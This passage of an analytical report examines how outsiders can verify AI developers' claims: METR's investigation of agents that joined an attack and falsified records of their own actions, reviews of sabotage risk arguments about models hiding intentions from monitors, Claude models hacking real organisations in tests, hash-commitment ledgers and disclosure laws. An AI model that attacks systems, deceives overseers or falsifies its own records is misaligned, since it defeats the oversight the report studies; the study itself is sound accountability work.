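OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. A set chosen that way contains too many attackers, so it can't show how many agents stayed out. It may also leave out agents that helped in less obvious ways. For the last visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that came from the two models involved and mentioned the message board's location. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The search rule was simple and close to one the investigators had suggested, and they could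 see what it would include.

OpenAI at first declined to provide broader data. On 3 August the investigators sent it a detailed request, but said they were willing to proceed without the data if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose that option because assembling the full set would take too long. The investigators' next draft warned that they had probably seen only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then collected the larger set, apparently partly because the investigators were free to report the gap.

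To estimate how much they were missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, every one of these agents would be in them. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. It then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

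With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, identified a likely author for another six, and found nothing for one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts accounted for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a little over 90% of it because many have short gaps. "Well over 95%" is a reasonable best estimate, but a sample with 99 successes in 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about 94.6% to almost 100%, so the true share could be slightly below 95%. Tracing messages also can't reveal a missing agent that only read the board, or one that communicated elsewhere. The investigators searched separately for other channels and believe that those carried a small minority of the communication.

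The extra data changed the answer to the question about concealment. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some records of their own actions, in roughly 7% of the transcripts and always on a small scale. A report published after the second visit would have been competent and properly stated its limitations, but it would have missed one of the most important findings.

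### Using an OpenAI model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

The investigators found mistakes in the model's work. One copy of the model missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to look again, it suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

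GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest in its analysis, because it had taken part in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had lied. Using another developer's model would have avoided this conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its confidential transcripts.

The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving people or trying to alert them, but had little time to read the results of some searches, including the one for agents evading security checks. They also had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had edited the transcripts, although they saw no sign of editing. The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board.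 The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

### Was the investigation independent?

The agreement let the investigators describe its general scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI allowed them to quote only thirty snippets of the agents' raw reasoning. Their private report had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the rest and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators revised the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

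Critics of such arrangements object more to the companies' power than to any particular redaction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the complaint that the companies have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate, and what reaches the public. OpenAI had all three kinds of control in this case.

The investigation also fell short of METR's own standard. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July, METR said outsiders would need to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incidents, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour to investigate such an incident thoroughly. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff and eventually got most of the transcripts, but they could run only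 the less important of the two models, and the training data was out of scope.

Wijk and colleagues themselves supply some of the best evidence for the critics' case. They say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern, which an accident investigator would not have, affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

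They still stand by their conclusions and think the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still under way, showed them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and provided more data when they said they needed it. The findings also support them to some extent, because a company with full control of the text would be very unlikely to publish that 700 of its agents had joined an attack or that some had falsified their records.

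But those findings are about the agents. From the start, the investigation excluded the questions most likely to embarrass OpenAI's management, such as whether the company's safeguards were adequate and how well it responded. The investigators seem to have been fairly independent in answering their questions, but much less so in choosing them.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A year earlier, METR had done a different kind of private review, checking an argument instead of investigating an event. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions of their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the unredacted report, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, sample data from alignment tests,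 and the evidence behind an earlier ruling on the model's autonomy. Anthropic also answered a checklist of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on, though METR could not publish the answers.

METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable, but it raised objections that it considered significant. Its main disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could hide bad intentions. Anthropic had argued that the model could not plan a complicated deception without writing down its reasoning, where monitors would probably see it. METR replied that concealment might not need planning, because training could have taught the model to habitually recognise tests or avoid mentioning misaligned goals. METR also thought that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data.

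The review led to at least one important correction. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks harmless. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outside reader of the published version could not have asked for those details, because Anthropic's original statement was confidential.

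Anthropic fixed many other problems before publication. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, though some of these were new. Anthropic said it largely agreed with its reviewers but did not endorse every concern.

Much of this depended on trusting Anthropic. METR could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into each new model. It planned to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, but interviewed only one, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with them. If one relevant employee in five knew that an answer was misleading, a single interview would miss the problem 80% of the time, while ten would miss it about 11% of the time. When it published the review, METR warned that its methods would not hold up against a developer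 trying to game them.

Later reviews were more critical, which shows that invited reviewers can at least disagree in public. In March 2026, METR (2026) criticized the strength of the reasoning in several parts of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) went further, saying that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk.

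### Redaction statements

In a redaction statement, a reviewer who has seen the full evidence tells the public whether the missing parts matter. The statement on the Hugging Face report says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

How much a reviewer's clean statement should reassure a reader depends on how free the reviewer was to report a problem. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the redactions hide something that would overturn the conclusion. If the reviewer would sign a clean statement 90% of the time when nothing important is missing, and 10% of the time when something is, the statement lowers that chance to about 3%. If pressure from the developer raised the 10% to 50%, the chance would fall only to about 12%. The statement covers only what the reviewer saw and the developer then removed,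 not data that the developer never handed over.

METR's agreements have allowed it to say very different amounts about redactions.

| Work | What the developer could do | What METR told readers about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Check the review for confidential information | The redactions in Anthropic's report were justified, and only those on the differences between models were material |
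| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Nothing important was missing beyond what the text noted |
| Test of OpenAI's monitoring system, October 2026 | Redact sensitive information from a broad summary | METR could not disclose them independently |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact commercially sensitive findings | Some key findings behind the conclusions about risk were missing |

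Readers have the least evidence for the case in the third row. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its system for monitoring agents but agreed to publish only a summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had since patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

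In the last case, the redactions hid support for an alarming claim. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, after an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

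ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes in full Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote "We redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. That is a plausible reason for withholding them, but outsiders still can't judge the quality of the evidence about bottlenecks. They should give METR's conclusion some weight, because METR saw the data and admitted the gap, but less than if they could check it themselves. The same would apply if METR had found that progress was slowing.

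### The embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow up on surprising results without negotiating a new agreement each time, which would remove one of the main constraints on the Hugging Face investigators.

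Anthropic has gone further towards keeping its pledge. It first chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The choice was awkward because Anthropic pays for the work and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

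In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. According to CNA, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

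UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank inspectors work for a regulator that can compel answers, while Anthropic could end METR's access. METR can also publish, whereas the public normally never sees inspectors' reports on individual banks.

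OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, which Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; restrictions on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
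| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling an accord that it and other companies had signed at the White House, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

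Three safety researchers who were closely involved with the Hugging Face report, and whom OpenAI recently dismissed, say the company is retreating from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. The three may well have a grievance, since OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over how they had shared information during an outside collaboration, but the published terms support their main complaint.

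Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, which would give readers more information than silence.

Preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes. Anthropic brought in METR to investigate several incidents in which Claude models had hacked real organisations during tests. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. While gathering material for METR in August, it found a fourth in transcripts that the search had missed, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened*.

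The terms of that investigation are broader than those OpenAI gave for Hugging Face. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that METR will see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with METR. As of 23 November, METR's *Updates* listed two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but nothing on the hacking incidents.

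## Commitments that can be checked later

When METR or another invited reviewer vouches for redacted evidence, readers have to trust the reviewer. A developer can also make a commitment that anyone will be able to check, by publishing a short code computed from a text and releasing the text later. Anthropic has done this for thousands of software flaws that its Claude models reported.

### How a hash commitment works

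A hash function, H, turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a completely different code. With a good function, nobody can work back from the code to the text or find two texts that share a code.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hazardous questions in March, and the model answers 61 correctly. The developer doesn't want to publish the score yet, so it makes a hash commitment:

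1. It writes "The model answered 61 of 100 questions correctly" and generates a long random string, r.
2. It publishes c = H(text, r).
3. In September it publishes the text and r.
4. Anyone can now compute H(text, r) and compare the answer with c.

The random string prevents outsiders from guessing the score. Without it, an outsider could hash the same sentence with every score from 0 to 100 and see which of the 101 codes matched. With 128 random bits added, they would have to try about 2¹²⁸ strings for each score. The string matters much less for a long document that nobody could guess.

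If the codes match in September, the text existed when the developer published c, and nobody has changed it since. The developer could still have invented the score, left out a second test with a worse result, or chosen unusually easy questions.

The developer could also have published 101 codes in March, one for each possible score, and later revealed the score behind only the one it liked. Outsiders therefore need to know how many commitments a developer has made and what happened to each. They also need a record of the date from a source the developer doesn't control, such as a copy that someone else saved.

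### The April claim about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to make it generally available because of its hacking ability. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so they could fix their software before similar models became common.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had already found thousands of serious ones. They also reported a large jump in its ability to turn a flaw into a working attack. On one test based on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. (The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these were not attacks on Firefox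 as people use it.)

Outsiders could check very little of this. The maintainers of the affected software had so far fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and describing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. That is a better reason for secrecy than most of those developers give, because the harm is specific and the reason mostly stops applying once users have installed a fix.

Anthropic described a few fixed flaws in full, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD. For others that it mentioned but could not describe, it published 15 hash codes and promised to release the documents behind them within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files "could be empty", but under the hash function Anthropic used, an empty file gives a code beginning 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 does. The files could still contain anything else. On 17 July the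 post still showed only the codes; for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

### What critics and the UK government's testers said

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often Anthropic's model raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the model's unfiltered findings were wrong. Schneier and Lie called for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

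A much more hostile post on the blog flyingpenguin, *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), argues that the announcement's best-known example, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, was not a new discovery. According to the post, MIT fixed the same shared code in 2007, FreeBSD imported the unfixed version a year later, and the fix was in the model's training data. Carlini and colleagues had argued that finding an unknown flaw rules out memorisation. If flyingpenguin is right, that argument fails for the FreeBSD flaw but not for the other examples. The flaw had still gone unfixed in FreeBSD for 17 years.

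The UK AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos directly, which most critics could not. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that, in April tests, the institute found Mythos better at hacking than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) cites the institute's later finding that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The two findings are compatible because at least one of the simulated networks had no active defences, and the April tests apparently used an earlier version of the model.

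### Whether other models could find the same flaws

AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding flaws, tried the showcased examples on cheaper models. According to Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE extracted the flawed function, added some context about how the program used it, and asked each model to look for security problems. In AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, small models scanned whole codebases. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave leading models the right files but no hints.

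| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, first test | The flawed function, with context | All eight models found it | One explained it fully, one partly |
| AISLE, follow-up | The whole codebase, through AISLE's scanning program | Found repeatedly | No rediscovery claimed |
| Semgrep | The right file | No model found it | No model found it |

flyingpenguin wrongly describes all eight models in the first test as open-weight (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for one, is closed) and doesn't mention that AISLE had pointed them to the flawed code. It also lists a reproduction by Niels Provos, the engineer who wrote the OpenBSD flaw in 1998. He reportedly found it again with his own program, using two older Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1.

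A reader of the first test pointed out that one of the small models still reported a flaw after FreeBSD had fixed the code. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the fixed version in 12. A flag multiplied the odds that the code was flawed by only 1.5. If one function in 100 were flawed and a scanner made errors at those rates, about 1.5% of its flags would be right. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because fixed code resembles flawed code more than ordinary code does, and one of the six models made no mistakes. But it shows why recognising a flaw in an isolated function is much easier than finding one among thousands of functions.

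Fort acknowledges that the first test does not show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own. The follow-up gives stronger evidence that they could find it, although AISLE already knew by then that the flaw existed. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that some open-source models were already finding flaws at a similar level. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws was probably less exceptional than the April post implied, at least compared with other models working inside a well-designed scanning program.

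None of these tests measured the model's ability to build complete attacks from flaws, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* as Anthropic's main concern. The gap looks larger there. On ExploitBench, an academic test that uses known flaws in a browser component, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of attack on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on one or two. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench, so an independent repeat would be useful.

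### What the ledger adds

In May 2026 Anthropic launched a public ledger of flaws in open-source software. It lists a hash for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each hash commits Anthropic to a document that names the project, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and gives Claude's severity rating. Anthropic publishes the document when the disclosure period ends. The 2 November edition (Anthropic, 2026) contains 7,349 hashes and the following totals.

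| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 | – |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 63% of those reported |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
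| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

These totals partly answer Schneier and Lie, since they include a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. But that rate applies only to the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed. The share of all candidates that are genuine could be anywhere from 16%, if all the unreviewed ones are false alarms, to 99%, if none are.

Anthropic prioritises severe findings, so the 17% is not a random sample. Claude rated 27% of its candidates high or critical in May, but it had given those ratings to 77% of the 1,868 reviewed findings whose ratings appear in the November ledger. But the confirmation rate has risen as the firms worked through more of the list, from 90.6% of the 1,752 severe candidates assessed by May. That rate also counts flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

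The rate can be very different for a single project. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recalls that Mythos reported five flaws when it scanned curl, a widely used data-transfer tool. Curl's lead developer judged three to be false alarms, one an ordinary bug and one a real vulnerability. If each report had a 94.2% chance of being real, three or more false alarms in five would occur in about one in 560 such scans. Curl is an unusually hard case because it is among the most heavily checked programs, but the result is still a reason not to apply 94.2% to every project.

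The low number of patches reflects maintainers' workload more than whether the flaws are real. Many maintainers are unpaid volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, so a missing patch is weak evidence that a flaw didn't exist, even though a patch is good evidence that one did.

### How severe the flaws are

Anthropic reports that the firms agreed exactly with Claude's severity ratings in 88% of cases, close to the 89% it reported in April. The counts behind the 88% show much lower agreement on the most serious findings. Of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, the firms agreed on 170, or 56%.

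Even the 88% may be too high. In May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 flaws that Claude rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for 1,094 of them (69%). The equivalent figure in the November ledger is 96%. Selection probably explains the difference. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but the November comparison covers only 1,868, almost the same number as the 1,862 reviewed findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Since Anthropic reports severe findings first, the comparison probably omits many that the firms downgraded.

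Maintainers were even more sceptical. By Garrity's count, of the findings both had rated by early September, Claude had put 91.5% in the top two classes and maintainers had put 51.3% there. Anthropic says maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see, which may explain part of the gap.

### Opened and withdrawn entries

Anthropic gives no running total of the entries it has opened or withdrawn. The November edition lists 98 findings with public advisories, about 1.3% of the hashes. Anthropic has probably opened somewhat more than that, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without issuing an advisory.

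Garrity's September count is the most recent breakdown. Of 2,736 entries, 202 were fixed, 245 withdrawn, two duplicates, 2,096 reported but not marked as fixed, and 191 not yet reported. Withdrawals outnumbered fixes, which made Garrity doubt the confirmation rate Anthropic was then claiming. By November the ledger held about 2,260 more hashes than Anthropic counted as reported. The extra hashes are presumably a mix of withdrawn, duplicate and unreported entries.

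Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists innocent reasons for a withdrawal, such as the flaw already being known or an edit to the document producing a new hash. For example, the ledger listed a flaw in the publishing software Ghost under one identifier in June and a different one in November. The identifier is part of the hashed document, so the hash must have changed too. But an entry withdrawn before opening shows only its hash and date, so outsiders can't distinguish a corrected typing error from a false alarm. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the reason for every withdrawal, which would rarely help an attacker.

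Anthropic does correct its totals. Between October and November, it lowered three of them, including the number of reported flaws, because it found that many reports were duplicates.

The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and says it can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. Copies kept by outsiders are better evidence. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the first totals on a public mailing list on 23 May, so anyone can confirm that Anthropic was then claiming 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects.

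Anthropic has also been slow to open entries. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found in June that ten entries remained unopened past the 90-day limit in Anthropic's policy, though the policy allows exceptions.

### Which parts of the April claim now stand

| Part of the claim | Standing in November 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models find real, unknown flaws in important software | Confirmed | 629 patches and maintainers' public advisories |
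| Mythos Preview had found thousands of high or critical flaws by April | Plausible but unconfirmed | The ledger shows 1,411 that outside firms rated high or critical, 189 of them critical |
| It finds and exploits flaws in every major operating system and browser | Mostly untested in public | The ledger covers only open-source software |
| It builds attacks far better than earlier Claude models | Supported, but not by the ledger | Anthropic's Firefox test, the UK institute's tests and ExploitBench |
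| It finds flaws far better than other companies' models | Disputed | AISLE's and Semgrep's conflicting results |

The ledger isn't enough to settle the second row, partly because it combines a year of work by several Claude models. Anthropic's list of what each hash covers doesn't include which model found the flaw, so opening every entry still wouldn't show how many Mythos Preview found.

Anthropic said in May that the Glasswing partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. No ledger covers these separate findings. Quartz (2026) reported that month that Anthropic had begun to let partners share findings with regulators and the public, so outsiders may be able to check some of them through the partners' reports.

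Counting flaws can't settle the normative question of whether Anthropic was right to withhold the model. The case for withholding it depends mostly on how much it would have helped attackers compared with what they could already use. The comparison of attack-building ability is more relevant to that than the ledger of flaws.

### Proving that a test took place

A hash can commit a developer to a test result, but it can't show that the developer ran the test on the model it named. Secure hardware can supply some of that evidence. The processor runs the model and the test in a sealed area, then signs a statement containing hashes of the model, the test and the result. An outsider can check the signature against the chip maker's key without seeing the model or the questions. If the developer later sells a model with the same hash, customers know it is the one tested.

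Secure hardware is fast enough to use with large models. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the secure mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 in secure hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes related technology, but its purpose is to protect model weights and users' data.

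*TEE.fail* (2025) showed that someone with physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys and forge such statements. A developer usually controls the servers that run its tests, so a sceptic would want somebody else to host them.

Zero-knowledge proofs let outsiders check a result without having to trust the chip. Each one proves mathematically that a computation gave a stated result and reveals nothing else about its hidden inputs. The developer commits to its model's weights, runs the test, and publishes a proof that those weights produced those answers. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 2,400 test prompts would take 25 days on one machine, and the leading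 models are much larger.

Both methods would make it harder to invent a score or swap the model, but they wouldn't reveal whether the questions were too easy or whether the developer had tested 27 versions and published only the best result.

### Formal proofs from unreleased models

OpenAI has credited its models with answering long-standing open problems in mathematics. When a model writes an answer as a formal proof, in a language such as Lean, outsiders can check it without the model, the prompts or the developer's cooperation. A small, widely tested program verifies each step from the axioms to the conclusion. Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the developer's claim and that the proof makes no extra assumptions. An ordinary written proof takes much longer to check, and even experts can miss an error in it.

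A formal proof establishes a theorem regardless of who wrote the proof, but it is weaker evidence about the model because it doesn't show how many problems the model failed to solve or how much help people gave it. Similarly, maintainers can reproduce a patched software flaw without access to Mythos Preview, but they can't tell from the flaw what found it.

A claim that a model is safe rarely takes this form. It means that no prompt an attacker might try will cause unsafe behavior, and outsiders can't test that without using the model.

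## Legal duties to keep, disclose and correct records

Outsiders who can't use a model depend on what its developer recorded about it. METR and other invited reviewers see some of those records under agreements that the developer can end. Legislators have begun to require some of this record-keeping and disclosure.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the Illinois law. All three laws apply to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but reserve most duties for "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They concern catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or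 serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes control.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models more broadly. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable ones can comply. A developer may decline to follow the Code, but must then show in another way that it meets the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

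| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| What the public sees about a model's risks | Summaries at release | Summaries at release | Summaries at release; redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
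| Who receives unredacted text | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically | The auditor | The EU's AI Office |
| How long the developer keeps it | Redacted information: 5 years | Redacted information: 5 years | Redacted information: 5 years; audit report: deployment plus 5 years | Records of evaluations: 10 years from release |
| What triggers a new risk summary or report | A new or substantially modified model | The same | The same | Also, evidence that undermines the case for accepting the risk |
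| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What developers have to keep

Under SB 53, a developer may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the removed information for five years.

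The five-year duty lasts longer than most models stay on sale, but it covers only information that the developer redacted from a document it had to publish. A large developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results for each new model. If it writes a one-paragraph summary and leaves out the prompts and transcripts, it has redacted nothing. This provision therefore does not require it to keep them, and it can legally delete the records that an outsider would most want in a later dispute.

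New York first went further than California, then copied its wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the version that the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep documentation about their safety protocols for five years and make unredacted versions available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The amended act of March 2026 removed that access requirement. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have given the attorney general the unredacted protocol.

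The EU Code comes closer to preserving the records a reanalysis would need. Developers who sign it must keep detailed descriptions of their safeguards and their evaluations, including the results, and give them to the AI Office on request. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also requires them to keep a model's documentation up to date and retain earlier versions, so an official can see what changed. But a developer could meet the duty to describe an evaluation in detail without keeping every transcript.

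None of these laws requires a developer to prove that the text it kept is the text it redacted. A developer could prove this with little effort by publishing a hash commitment to the full document alongside the redacted version.

### What makes a developer revise a claim

In the three states, the duty to publish something new mostly arises from the developer's own actions. A developer must issue a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It must also have a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and if it materially changes that framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But if an outside study undermines last year's risk summary and the developer changes nothing, no provision clearly requires it to correct the summary.

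The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk fills part of this gap. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a claim that was honest when made probably doesn't become a violation because contrary evidence appears later. A developer that repeats the claim after reading that evidence would have a much weaker defence. The ban also covers misleading statements that exaggerate the risk.

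The EU Code contains the only explicit duty to reopen a claim. Before release, a developer writes a model report that justifies accepting the model's risks. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples include new capabilities, a serious incident involving the same or a similar model, and developments that cast doubt on the original evaluations. For its most capable models, a developer must generally provide an updated report at least every six months, with a log of what changed and why.

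Under the last of those examples, an undercutting defeater is enough to require a revision. The developer must revise its report if the evidence no longer supports the conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The rerun of Meta's cybersecurity tests is the kind of evidence that could qualify. But a developer that had overstated a model's danger would not have to revise its report on this ground, because the risk would still be acceptable.

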